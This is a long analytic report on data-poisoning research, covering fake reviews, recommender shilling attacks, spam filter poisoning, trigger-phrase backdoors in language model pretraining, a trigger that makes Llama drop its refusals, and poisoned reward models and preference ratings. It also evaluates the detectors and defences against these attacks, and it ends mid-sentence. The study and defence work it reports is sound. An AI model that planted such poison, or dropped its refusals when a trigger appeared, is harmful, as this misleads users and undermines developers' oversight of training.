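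Larger models were easier to poison in these tests. The error rate with 3 billion parameters was more than twice that with 770 million, and was already so high that it could rise little further at 11 billion. The pattern reversed when the researchers tried to make the model fail at every task that mentioned the name, including summaries and question answering. Average scores then fell by 36.9 points for the smallest model and 25.0 for the largest.

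### What each defence cost

Wan and colleagues tried three defences on the model with 3 billion parameters, each against 100 false-label examples:

| Defence | Error rate on Bond texts | Loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | – |
| Remove the 6.3% of examples that the model fits worst, then retrain | 35.2% | 3.0% |
| Train for two rounds instead of ten | 21.4% | 4.5% |
| Learn at a tenth of the speed | 29.9% | 8.0% |

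The first defence removed half of the poison but discarded about 270 genuine examples for 50 poisoned ones. Its performance also depends heavily on how long the model has trained. These figures come from a model after two rounds of training, when it had learned ordinary sentiment but not yet the false labels. After six rounds it had learned the false labels too, and the operator would have had to discard 53.2% of the data to remove half of the poison.

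The other two defences rely on the same delay, and stopping early also weakened correct-label poison. But the poison had not reduced ordinary accuracy, so an operator who adopts one of these defences as a precaution accepts a definite loss of accuracy on every task to avoid a possible error about one name. The filter would also work poorly against glowing paid reviews with correct labels, because the model fits those easily.

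### Whether the number or the share matters

If poison has to make up 2% of the data, as it did in these tests, an attacker would need 100,000 examples in a training set of five million. If 100 examples are enough at any size, large training sets offer no protection. The best-known evidence that a nearly fixed number is enough comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers tested this mainly in *pretraining*, the stage before instruction tuning in which a model learns from an enormous quantity of text.

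The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Every size was trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, and the two smallest were also trained on half and double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Three runs of every combination produced 72 models. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The documents were intended to teach the model to write gibberish after the phrase and behave normally otherwise.

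The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a 22-fold difference. Souly and colleagues also used fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) to teach Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, to drop its refusals after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

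Biasing a language model towards some products may take more than 250 fake reviews. Producing gibberish after a fixed phrase is a very narrow behaviour, and the model learns little about an artificial trigger from ordinary text. In the kettle example, too, only genuine mentions of the brand diluted the poison, and a larger training set normally contains more of those if the brand is famous. The near-constant number is therefore most plausible for a product that almost nobody else has written about.

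The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on what the attacker wants the model to learn. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately across 161 fine-tuning runs and again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered, rather than their share of the data. But models never learned the study's more complicated behaviour from fewer than 750 poisoned examples.

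### Follow-ups on dilution and later training

In one set of experiments, adding clean data made the poison stronger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned two language models on 600 requests for the name of a bird. Every request came from a user called Michael, and every answer was an obsolete name from a nineteenth-century book. When Michael then asked general questions, at most 10% of the models' answers read as if they were written in that century. After the researchers added 20,000 examples in which other users were given current bird names, the rate rose to 72% in one model and 77% in the other. It stayed low for users with other names.

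Their explanation also makes sense for reviews. If a model is trained only on fake praise for one kettle, nothing in the data shows whether the praise goes with the brand or with kettle reviews in general. Adding genuine reviews of other kettles, some of them scathing, makes the brand name the feature that distinguishes the fakes. On a real review site the fakes are always mixed with such reviews, so a laboratory test of the poison alone could underestimate its effect. However, mixing in clean examples did not make up for having few poisoned ones. With 100 poisoned examples instead of 600 and the same total, the rate in one of the models was only 7.7%.

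Souly and colleagues did not test whether poison from pretraining survives instruction tuning. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that such poison can survive several stages of clean training, though in a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts.

The test closest to a marketing campaign gave a less alarming result for large models. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) added short passages favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. These passages made up 0.001% to 0.1% of the pretraining text. The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to two statements that were identical except for which company they favoured. After pretraining, the models clearly favoured the promoted company. After clean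 instruction tuning, the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, and the two largest kept less than 15%. Wan and colleagues' sentiment tests showed the opposite size trend, but there the poison was in the instruction-tuning data and no clean stage followed.

Graf and colleagues also estimated how many planted comments would reach a training set. In a sample of 181,857 web pages, 3.4% had a comment section. About 72% of simulated comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that developers use to select training data. Together, these rates give a 0.13% chance per page, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data. Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments. The estimate assumes that moderators leave the comments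 up, and it is for web pages in general. Shops that block automated copying could be harder to reach.

These attacks are all targeted, but the share of poisoned text does matter for indiscriminate damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a portion of the pretraining text and found that the model became worse overall at predicting clean text as that portion grew.

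### Fabricated ratings and reward models

Developers also train language models on people's judgments of their answers. In one common method, they first train a *reward model*, a scoring model that gives each answer a number. It learns from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other, using the formula

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

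When a reward model scores one answer a point higher than another, the gap corresponds to a 73% chance that the higher-scoring answer is preferred. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that earn high scores, so if the reward model favours a brand, the language model learns to favour it too.

Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, tested this with six names, including Coca Cola, Pfizer and Shell. One of their datasets contained 349,000 pairs of answers from Reddit, where the up and down votes of ordinary users had decided which answer counted as better. They added 3,500 fabricated pairs, or 1%, that rewarded either praise or criticism of one name. A language model wrote the planted answers to resemble genuine popular ones. The second dataset had 44,000 pairs of chatbot answers, and the researchers added 2,000 (4.6%). The table shows how often the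 reward model gave the first answer the higher score, averaged over all names and over praise and criticism:

| Comparison | Reddit answers, clean → poisoned | Chatbot answers, clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine preferred answer against genuine rejected one | 72.6% → 72.7% | 71.8% → 71.8% |
| Planted opinion against genuine preferred answer | 64.7% → 89.8% | 22.2% → 87.8% |
| Planted opinion against the opposite opinion of the same name | 49.3% → 91.7% | 49.7% → 91.9% |

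The last row is the fairest test because a language model wrote both answers and both mention the same name. The clean reward model was at chance on this test, while the poisoned one scored the answer with the attacker's opinion higher more than 90% of the time. When planted answers were compared with genuine ones on the Reddit data, even the clean model scored the planted answers higher 64.7% of the time, perhaps because a language model had written them more fluently. An operator who checked only the first row would not have detected the poisoning.

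In most of the experiments, one round of training against the poisoned reward model at least doubled how often the language model expressed the opinion the attacker wanted. Baumgärtner and colleagues found the planted pairs hard to detect, but using separate data for the reward model and the language model reduced the effect.

The attacker in this study can add finished pairs directly to the dataset, which a Reddit user cannot do. To produce the same 3,500 pairs on the site, a user would have to post the answers and get each one enough votes to beat a rival answer. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead assumed that the attacker could change existing labels. They reversed the preferences in a small set of pairs that most strongly favoured safe answers, which made the reward model much worse at judging safety but hardly affected its scores for ordinary chat.

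A chatbot user can only ask questions and rate the replies. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a user who asked the model to choose at random between a true and a false statement, then rated the false one favorably. The researchers trained the language model directly on the ratings, without a separate reward model. When 200 of 2,000 ratings were fabricated, the model picked a false claim about an invented animal in 51% to 65% of two-choice questions, up from 5%. Random guessing would produce a rate of about 51%, so that figure doesn't show that the model had firmly adopted the claim. In a test with false financial news, adding 100 fabricated ratings to 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate from 34% to 73%, so the number of fabricated ratings again mattered more than their share.

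The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. For the invented animal and the financial news, Hillel and colleagues saw no lasting change with up to 5,000 ratings, even when 40% were fabricated. With 5,000 fabricated ratings out of 10,000, the false claim appeared in 16% of answers. *Direct preference optimisation*, another way to train on preferences without a reward model, produced a rise of only about 11% in the two-choice test. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar gap with that method when 10% of the preference pairs were poisoned. The models learned the planted preference but only partly expressed it in their answers.

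A kettle maker would face this gap if its staff upvoted every answer that recommended its kettle. Shoppers usually ask a chatbot in their own words which kettle to buy, and they seldom give it two brands to choose from.

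## How far poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy

Most of the attacks described so far targeted one product or name and hardly changed the model's overall accuracy. Attacks meant to lower overall accuracy can reduce it a lot. In the most damaging test on reviews, poison equal to 3% of the training data raised a sentiment classifier's error from 12% to 29%. But that attacker knew the training data, the test data and the training method, which someone posting reviews on a shop's website doesn't know. When researchers removed suspected fake reviews from real Yelp and Amazon data, the average error of recommenders mostly changed by about 1% or less, and sometimes the error rose.

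### A dictionary sent to a spam filter

The classic case involves emails, not reviews. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a filter that people had downloaded more than 700,000 times. SpamBayes learns from emails marked as spam or legitimate, and the researchers assumed that an organisation retrains it regularly on the mail it receives. An attacker can then add training examples just by sending messages, much as a reviewer can by posting. The filter gives each word a score, which before a small correction for rare words is

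score = share of spam with the word ÷ (share of spam with the word + share of legitimate mail with the word).

The attacker sends emails that contain a whole dictionary. The organisation correctly labels them as spam, which raises the spam score of every word in them. Suppose the training set holds 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails, and "invoice" appears in 5 spam and 50 legitimate ones, which gives it a score of 0.09. After 101 dictionary emails, it appears in 106 of 5,101 spam emails and its score rises to 0.68. A common word that appears in 200 spam and 2,000 legitimate emails starts with the same score but rises only to 0.13. The attack therefore works mainly through uncommon words, but it affects so many of them that ordinary emails start to look like spam.

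In an experiment with 10,000 training emails, 101 attack emails (1%) made a spam filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Each attack email contained 90,000 words taken from Usenet, an old network of discussion forums. Nelson and colleagues concluded that most users would be better off without the filter.

The 1% is a share of the number of emails, however, and the attack emails were very long. Nelson and colleagues point out that 204 of them contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, so 101 contained about three times as many. Reviews are much shorter, with IMDB film reviews averaging 234 words. At that length, it would take about 385 reviews to include 90,000 words once and almost 39,000 to repeat them 101 times, which is nearly four times the number of genuine training emails.

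The more successful of two defences measured how each new email affected the filter's accuracy. It trained a small filter on 20 emails, with and without the new one, and counted the mistakes on 50 others, repeating this five times with different samples. Adding a dictionary email reduced the number of legitimate emails classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while adding an ordinary spam email reduced it by at most 4.4. A cut-off between the two flagged every dictionary email in the test and no ordinary spam. But the defence failed against emails designed to block one particular future message, because they had little effect on how the filter classified other mail. Fake reviews praising a single kettle would probably get past it for the same reason.

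The other defence adjusted the filter's cut-offs to the scores in its training data. It stopped legitimate mail from being classed as spam, but even with 1% poison it left almost all spam in the "unsure" category.

### Film reviews chosen to do the most damage

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, attacked a review classifier called a linear support vector machine. It adds up word weights, as the kettle classifier does, but training sets those weights to separate positive and negative reviews by as wide a margin as possible. Poison equal to 3% of the clean data raised the classifier's error on IMDB reviews from 12% to 29%. The same share raised a spam filter's error from 3% to 24% on emails from the energy company Enron.

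The operator in these tests first ran a program to remove unusual training examples. Koh and colleagues tried five such programs, and the attacks got past them partly by placing poison examples close together. One program removes a review if it is far from its fifth-nearest neighbour in the data. It would catch a single strange review, but it would miss six near-copies because each has five close neighbours. None of the five programs searched for near-duplicates, which might have caught the copies.

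Koh and colleagues gave the attacker more knowledge than a real one would probably have, to find the worst case. The poison also consisted of word counts, not sentences. They acknowledge that a human expert might still find such examples odd, and a review site's moderators would see the text. The result shows how badly 3% of the data can damage this classifier, but not that a group of paid reviewers could cause that damage.

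Classifiers trained on film reviews are also vulnerable. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017), Steinhardt, Koh and Liang raised the error on the IMDB review dataset from 12% to 23% with 3% poisoned data, while two image datasets were resistant to attack. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) attributes IMDB's vulnerability partly to overlap between its two classes. Many positive and negative reviews use similar words, so a linear classifier places them near the boundary, where a small change in its weights can reverse their predicted labels.

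Neural classifiers can lose accuracy too. In *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025), RoBERTa's accuracy on IMDB fell substantially as an attacker changed more labels. The attacker reversed the labels of the most influential genuine reviews, which an ordinary reviewer can't do.

### Raising a recommender's error for everyone

The best-known attempt to make a recommender worse overall is by Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*. They attacked two forms of matrix factorisation using MovieLens data, which contained 20 million ratings by 138,000 users. The attacker knew all the ratings, the algorithm and its settings, and could add fake users who each rated a limited number of films. The aim was to maximise

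total disturbance = Σ (prediction after the attack − prediction before the attack)²,

where the sum runs over all the films that users had not rated.

The attack starts with fake users who rate randomly chosen films. It calculates how a small change to each fake rating would alter the trained model's predictions, moves every rating in the direction that disturbs the predictions more, retrains the model and repeats. Since real users don't pick films at random, a statistical test could tell these fakes apart. A second version starts with fake ratings close to each film's usual ones, then discards all but the most extreme. It disturbed the predictions slightly less, but the same test no longer found a significant difference between the films that fake and real users had rated.

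Li and colleagues present the resulting errors only in graphs. A reviewer for NIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, observed in a published review that the optimised attacks did little better than random fake ratings until fake profiles reached 10% or even 15% (NIPS, 2016). On the full MovieLens data, 10% would be about 13,800 accounts.

Li and colleagues calculate the root mean square error (RMSE) by comparing predictions after the attack with those before it, not with users' real ratings, so their graphs also don't show how much less accurate the recommender became. If a user would give a film four stars and the attack moves the prediction from three to four, this counts as a one-star error even though the prediction is now right. Suppose a recommender has an RMSE of 0.90 stars against real ratings, and an attack changes its predictions by 0.30 stars on Li and colleagues'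 measure. If the changes are unrelated to the existing errors, the RMSE against real ratings rises to √(0.90² + 0.30²), or about 0.95, an increase of 0.05.

Few people other than a platform's competitors have a reason to pay to lower a model's overall accuracy. The effect may also fade as the platform collects more genuine data, though Wang and colleagues say researchers have hardly studied this possibility. A seller would prefer to leave everyone else's recommendations alone. Li and colleagues model this by reversing the sign of the disturbance in their formula, so that the attacker promotes an item while disturbing other predictions as little as possible.

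### Removing the fakes that people really posted

All of these attacks were simulated. Shrestha, Spezzano and Pera instead trained recommenders on real Yelp and Amazon data, with and without the accounts that appeared to have posted fake reviews. They published a short study in 2018, *Who is Really Affected by Fraudulent Reviews?*, and a larger one in 2021, *An Empirical Analysis of Collaborative Recommender Systems Robustness to Shilling Attacks*.

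On Yelp, the researchers classed a user as a spammer if Yelp had filtered out at least one of the user's reviews. Amazon doesn't publish a list of filtered reviews, so there they classed a user as a spammer if the user had given four or five stars in a review that at most 40% of voters found helpful. The table shows some of the 2021 results. The first two recommenders are versions of matrix factorisation, and the third, BPR, learns to rank items. NDCG@5 here measures how high the recommender places items that users liked in a five-item list, so higher scores are better.

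| Dataset | Users | Businesses or products | Spammers | RMSE of PMF, with → without spammers | RMSE of FunkSVD, with → without | NDCG@5 of BPR, with → without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp hotels | 5,027 | 72 | 14.9% | 1.125 → 1.124 | 1.023 → 1.019 | 0.023 → 0.030 |
| Yelp restaurants | 34,523 | 129 | 20.3% | 1.040 → 1.037 | 0.993 → 0.981 | 0.088 → 0.087 |
| Amazon beauty | 167,725 | 29,004 | 3.6% | 0.912 → 0.905 | 0.637 → 0.644 | 0.801 → 0.828 |
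| Amazon health | 311,636 | 39,539 | 4.1% | 1.053 → 1.051 | 0.994 → 0.933 | 0.794 → 0.827 |

Across the recommenders tested, removing the spammers lowered RMSE in 11 of 16 comparisons, left it unchanged in three and raised it in two. NDCG@5 improved in 14 of 20 comparisons and got worse in four. Most changes were tiny. The one large fall in RMSE, for FunkSVD on Amazon health products, is hard to reconcile with the paper's breakdown by user type, in which only one of ten groups showed a statistically significant change for that recommender.

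Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. In the 2018 study, removing spammers from the Amazon beauty data raised PMF's RMSE from 0.871 to 0.901. In 2021, with the same method and settings but a slightly different set of spammers, removing them lowered it from 0.912 to 0.905. Changes of this size may depend more on details of the experiment than on the fake reviews.

Removing a spammer also deletes all of that user's honest reviews, and a recommender trained on less data tends to be less accurate. This loss could hide any gain in accuracy from removing the fakes. Neither study removed the same number of randomly chosen users for comparison, which would have separated the two effects. In simulations, fake profiles work by resembling genuine users who have rated many of the same items. They had little chance to do so here, because the datasets contain only 1.2 to 1.9 ratings per user.

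The predicted ratings of attacked items moved by an average of 0.09 to 0.16 stars in the 2021 study. Shrestha and colleagues contrast this with shifts of 0.5 to 1.5 stars in earlier simulations, and argue that the smaller shift might not be enough to promote or demote a product. Removing the spammers barely changed the overall hit ratio, although the researchers had expected fewer attacked items to reach users' top five.

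That hit ratio is a poor test on Yelp, though. A business counted as attacked if it had at least one spam review, and the hotel data contain about 750 spammers for 72 hotels. If every hotel had been attacked, the average hit ratio across them couldn't change, because one hotel can gain a place only if another loses it.

Both studies conclude that spam harms some users more than others, but they disagree about which users. In 2018, Shrestha and colleagues reported that spam worsened recommendations for 26.6% of genuine users in the Yelp restaurant data and 0.7% in the Amazon beauty data. In the 2021 study, the Amazon beauty figure was 29%, consisting of users whose ratings differ from the majority's. This later figure appears to count everyone in the groups whose average results got worse, including users whose own recommendations did not get worse.

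The evidence on naturally occurring fakes is therefore thin and mixed. It makes a large effect on these recommenders' average accuracy unlikely, but provides little information about individual products. There seems to be no published comparison of sentiment classifiers trained with and without the reviews a platform filtered out.

### When the fake-review detector learns from wrong labels

These studies depend on Yelp's filter being right, and so do many fake-review detectors. *Detecting Singleton Review Spammers Using Semantic Similarity* (2016) used 57,000 reviews of 660 New York restaurants, treating those that Yelp didn't recommend as fake and the rest as truthful. Its second dataset, 9,000 Trustpilot reviews, relied on Trustpilot's own detection. But *The Groupon Effect on Yelp Ratings* (2012) reports that Yelp reviews moved in and out of the filter as their authors became more or less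 established on the site, so the same review could be labeled fake in one download and truthful in the next.

Such labels make it hard to tell how good a detector is. Suppose 150 of 1,000 reviews are fake, and the platform's filter catches 100 of them but also removes 50 honest ones. A perfect detector would flag all 150 fakes, but its precision and recall would both be only 67% when measured against the filter's labels. A detector that copied the filter exactly, mistakes included, would score 100% on both.

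Fake reviews that get past the filter can also poison the next detector, because they enter its training data labelled as truthful. If one broker's reviews regularly get through, the detector may learn to treat that broker's style as a sign of honesty. How much this lowers accuracy is an open question, since published tests of fake-review detectors don't seem to vary the number of fakes mislabelled as truthful in the training data.

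The closest measurement comes from *SpamDam* (2024), which describes a text-message spam detector trained on examples of spam that people post on social networks. The simulated attacker knew nothing about the model and reported harmless messages as spam. At the poisoning rates the researchers considered practical, the detector's recall fell by at most 1.6%, and its precision and false alarm rate hardly changed. An attacker who wants fake reviews to pass as genuine would instead need fake reviews to be labeled as genuine in the training data.

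### What an average error hides

Imagine that a shop tests its recommender on 100,000 genuine ratings and finds an RMSE of 1.00 star. A kettle accounts for 20 of those ratings, and its predictions are as accurate as the rest and neither too high nor too low on average. An attack then raises every prediction for the kettle by 1.5 stars. The mean squared error for the kettle rises from 1.00 to 1.00 + 1.5² = 3.25, so its own RMSE rises from 1.00 to 1.80. For the whole shop, the RMSE becomes

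√((99,980 × 1.00 + 20 × 3.25) ÷ 100,000) = 1.0002.

Nobody would notice this. If attackers did the same to products that account for 1% of the test ratings, the RMSE would still rise only to 1.01, a rise about as large as the change for FunkSVD on Yelp restaurants.

Averaging over attacked products alone helps, but it can still hide large changes to individual products. An average shift of 0.14 stars could mean that every product moved by 0.14, or that one in ten moved by 1.4 and the rest didn't move. The second case would matter much more to the sellers affected. Shrestha and colleagues' average also leaves out the direction of each change, so it can't distinguish promotion from demotion, or either from random variation between two training runs.

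An operator can look for affected products by training the model with and without the suspected fakes and listing those whose predicted rating or rank changed most. Training a third model after removing an equal number of randomly chosen accounts would show how much predictions change by chance. The operator can also check the average signed error for each product, which needs no retraining. With 20 genuine test ratings and typical errors of one star, the standard error of that average is about 0.22 stars, so a 1.5-star shift in the kettle's predictions would be obvious, but the operator would have to compare the models to find a 0.2-star shift.

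## Finding fake accounts before training and limiting their effect

An operator who suspects that some accounts are fake can try to remove them before training the recommender, or train it so that a few fakes have little effect, without having to identify them. *Improving the Shortest Plank* sorts most defences into these two groups, and notes that detectors often rely on assumptions about what an attack looks like or on labelled examples of attacks. The second group includes adversarial training and methods with a mathematical guarantee.

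### Asking whether a profile makes sense

Most detectors work with item numbers and ratings, so they can't detect when an account's purchases don't fit together. Running shoes, sports socks and a rain jacket suggest an obvious hobby, but a christening gown, a welder's apron and ballet shoes are harder to explain as one person's purchases. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to look for such mismatches.

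Running a language model on every account would take a lot of computation, so a simpler screen first picks out suspicious accounts. It flags an account if its record of items is unusually similar to another account's, or if unpopular items make up an unusually large share of the record. Any account that neither test flags is treated as genuine, so the language model never checks the fakes that the screen misses. On film data, the screen missed very few fakes.

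The language model then reads the titles and descriptions of the items in each suspect's history, along with some background on how genuine users of that site behave. It doesn't read the suspect's reviews. Li and colleagues first used Llama-3-70B, a large general-purpose model, to rate how genuine each account seemed, from 1 to 5. They then used reinforcement learning to train SemanticShield, a model with about a fiftieth as many parameters, to answer "real" or "fake". The training penalized missing a fake more heavily than accusing a genuine user.

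SemanticShield was tested on film ratings (MovieLens 1M), news reading (MIND) and Amazon clothing data against six attacks. These were the random and bandwagon attacks and four that build fake profiles with deep learning (PoisonRec, PipAttack, GTA and CLeaR). The training data contained fakes made by the same six methods, so the fairer test is on GOAT and FedRecAttack, two attacks absent from that data.

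| Dataset | Fakes caught, six known attacks | Genuine users flagged, known attacks | Fakes caught, GOAT | Fakes caught, FedRecAttack | Genuine users flagged, unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 100% | 0.03–0.10% | 100% | 100% | 0.07–0.10% |
| News | 98.3–100% | 0.22–0.26% | 100% | 98.3% | 0.23–0.25% |
| Clothing | 98.3–100% | 0.48–0.53% | 96.7% | 98.3% | 0.51% |

The untrained Llama model caught between 86% and 93% of the fakes on average, depending on the dataset, and flagged 0.7% to 2.3% of genuine users. Some older detectors were inconsistent. DGA-MFCA, for example, caught every random-attack fake in the film data but none in the news data. It caught 28% of bandwagon fakes in the film data and all of them in the news data.

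SemanticShield's near-perfect detection rates probably come from tests with only about 60 fake accounts each. All the rates are multiples of one-sixtieth (98.3% is 59 out of 60), even though 1% of the 50,000 news readers would be 500. A detector that misses 5% of fakes on average would still have almost a 5% chance of catching all 60.

None of the eight attacks was designed to fool a reader who understands what the items are. Li and colleagues didn't test R-Trojan or RAGAN, which build their fakes from real customers' histories. Those fakes may well look sensible to a language model. Statistical detectors have a similar problem. *Toward Robust Recommendation via Real-time Vicinal Defense* (2023) plotted the fakes from several attacks and found that they were often mixed among normal users.

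### Accounts run by language models

A language model can also operate the fake account. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2025) introduced Agent4SR, which uses a language model to simulate a customer whose ratings and reviews are consistent with each other. Agent4SR promoted target items more effectively than earlier attacks that need little knowledge of the system.

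*TH-GNN* (Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur, 2026) presents a detector for fake accounts that may look normal individually but may be detectable as a group because they review the same items within a short time. The detector is a neural network that works on a graph of users, reviews and items, in which every link carries the time of the review. It combines three kinds of evidence: who reviewed what, the text of the reviews and item descriptions, and the time between each user's reviews.

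The researchers used MovieLens 1M, which has no review text, and three datasets with text: Amazon books (294,000 users), Amazon clothing (39,000) and Yelp (31,000). They tested five attacks at sizes of 0.5%, 1% and 5%. They report that TH-GNN caught 93% to 95% of random-attack accounts and flagged 3.2% of genuine users. Agent4SR accounts were the hardest to find. TH-GNN caught 82.5% to 84.3% of them and flagged 4.4% of genuine users, while a simple detector based on rating statistics caught about 73% and flagged 12.5%. Removing the timing information hurt TH-GNN the most, raising its average false alarm rate from 4.1% to 6.5% at an attack size of 1%.

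These figures are inconsistent. At that attack size, Swarup and colleagues report that TH-GNN caught 89.6% of the fakes, flagged 4.1% of genuine users and had an F1 score of 0.872. But with 100 fakes and 10,000 genuine users, TH-GNN would flag about 90 fakes and 410 genuine users at those rates, giving a precision of 18% and an F1 score of 0.30. An F1 score of 0.872 would require roughly one fake for every four genuine users.

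For each combination of detector and attack, the false alarm rate is also identical to three decimal places on all four datasets, although one has almost fifty times as many users as another. Independent experiments would hardly ever match this closely. The set-up is puzzling too, because each fake account could rate up to 10% of the catalogue. In the clothing data that is 2,300 items, while the average genuine user has rated seven. If the fakes used that allowance, an operator could find them by counting each account's ratings.

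The results also don't establish that TH-GNN is better than SemanticShield, although Swarup and colleagues report that its F1 was 10.9 percentage points higher on Agent4SR accounts. They describe SemanticShield as a detector that looks for unusual review text and fails when there is none. But SemanticShield, as Li and colleagues built it, uses item descriptions, and it caught every fake account in the film data, which contains no reviews.

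Timing is still worth checking, and a shop has exact records of it. We don't know how much it helps in practice, because nobody posted these simulated accounts on a real site and their posting times reflect the researchers' choices. Paid reviewers who order a kettle and wait for delivery would leave a different pattern. Swarup and colleagues call for tests against attackers who adapt their timing, and expect the detector to need regular retraining as language models improve. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, report that coordinated groups of agent accounts make representative detectors less effective.

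### Why most flagged accounts can be genuine

When fake accounts are rare, a detector with low error rates can still flag more genuine accounts than fake ones. Suppose a site has 10,000 accounts, 100 of them fake, and its detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 2% of the genuine accounts. It flags 90 fake accounts and 198 genuine ones, so about 69% of the flagged accounts are genuine.

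The reason is that genuine accounts outnumber fakes by 99 to 1, so a small percentage of them is still a large number. In general,

share of flagged accounts that are genuine = (1 − p) × F ÷ ((1 − p) × F + p × D),

where p is the share of accounts that are fake, F is the false alarm rate and D is the share of fakes caught. For at least half of the flagged accounts to be fake in this example, the false alarm rate would have to be no more than about 0.9%. Catching all 100 fakes instead of 90 would hardly help, since 66% of the flagged accounts would still be genuine.

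The table applies the published rates to the same site of 10,000 accounts.

| Detector and test | Fakes flagged | Genuine accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticShield, films | 100 | 7 | 6% |
| SemanticShield, clothing | 100 | 50 | 34% |
| Untrained Llama-3-70B, clothing | 92 | 227 | 71% |
| TH-GNN, Agent4SR accounts | 83 | 436 | 84% |

If only 0.1% of accounts were fake, even SemanticShield on clothing data would flag five genuine users for every fake one. Operators rarely know what share of their accounts are fake, so it is hard for them to predict how likely a flagged account is to be fake.

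### What deletion costs

Deleting every flagged account in the 90% example would remove 2% of the genuine users' data and leave ten fakes. *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training* (2024) describes some loss of genuine data as inevitable with this kind of defence. The effect on the average recommendation can be very small.

Entezari and Papalexakis, in *Low-rank Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks in Recommender Systems*, measured it on data from Gowalla, the service for recording visited places. They added 131 fakes to about 13,100 genuine users and trained a simple classifier that caught about 85% of them. Here the hit ratio uses lists of 50 items:

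| | Hit ratio for target items | Hit ratio for places users actually visited |
|---|---|---|
| No fakes, no detector | 10.2% | 75.9% |
| Fakes, no detector | 14.2% | 75.8% |
| Fakes, flagged accounts removed | 11.0% | 75.9% |
| No fakes, flagged accounts removed | 10.1% | 75.8% |

The detector undid about four-fifths of the promotion. Running it when there was no attack lowered overall performance by about 0.1 percentage points. Entezari and Papalexakis conclude that mistaking a genuine user for a fake is safe, but missing a fake is harmful.

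Deleting suspected accounts before training can harm real users flagged by mistake, even if it may not hurt the recommender's average performance. Many recommenders can't make personal recommendations for a user whose data the operator deleted before training. A fairer option would be to leave suspects out of training but still make recommendations from their own history, which some models can do.

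SemanticShield's screen looks for people who mostly choose unpopular items, so its false alarms probably fall more on customers with unusual tastes. An obscure product may depend on these customers' ratings to dilute any fakes the screen misses. The language model might also flag an account shared by a family because its mix of choices looks incoherent.

Published tests seldom measure this kind of harm. Li and colleagues report how well the recommender ranked items that users had chosen, but not how far the target items fell once the fakes were removed. On the film data, the attacks lowered the overall hit ratio for lists of 50 from 34.7% to 34.3%, and SemanticShield brought it back to 34.5%. On the news data, the ratio was slightly lower after the clean-up than during the attack. These differences are too small for an operator to judge whether deleting the accounts was worthwhile.

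A less drastic approach keeps every account but weakens the influence of unusual patterns. Entezari and Papalexakis replaced the table of user records with a simpler approximation that preserves broad patterns and loses small irregularities. The fakes raised the target items' hit ratio by 3.9 percentage points without this step, but by only 0.3 points with one version of it, and overall performance hardly changed. The method needs no examples of fakes. However, the researchers chose which versions to report because they worked, and an attacker who knew about the method might design fakes that survive it.

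### A guarantee from random subsets

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) designed *PORE* to withstand attacks that nobody has invented yet. It turns any recommender into one that guarantees that, with at most e fake accounts, a user's top ten will include at least r items from a given set, whatever the fake accounts rate. The set can be the user's original recommendations or items the user is known to like. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows all the data and the algorithm, and each fake account rates the whole catalogue.

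A small random group of users will often contain no fakes, so PORE draws many such groups, trains a separate recommender on each and combines their results by vote. In the main experiments, each recommender votes for one item for every user in its group, and PORE recommends the ten items with the most votes for that user.

The smaller MovieLens dataset has 943 users. Suppose each recommender is trained on a group of 200 users, and 1,000 of the groups include Alice. Without any fakes, film A gets 400 of those groups' votes, film B gets 100 and every other film gets fewer. If someone adds one fake account, it ends up in about 21% of Alice's groups. The other 79% contain only genuine users, so their votes split as before, with about 316 for A and 79 for B. In the worst case, all 211 recommenders whose groups include the fake vote for B. That brings B to 290, so film A still wins whatever ratings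 the fake account gives.

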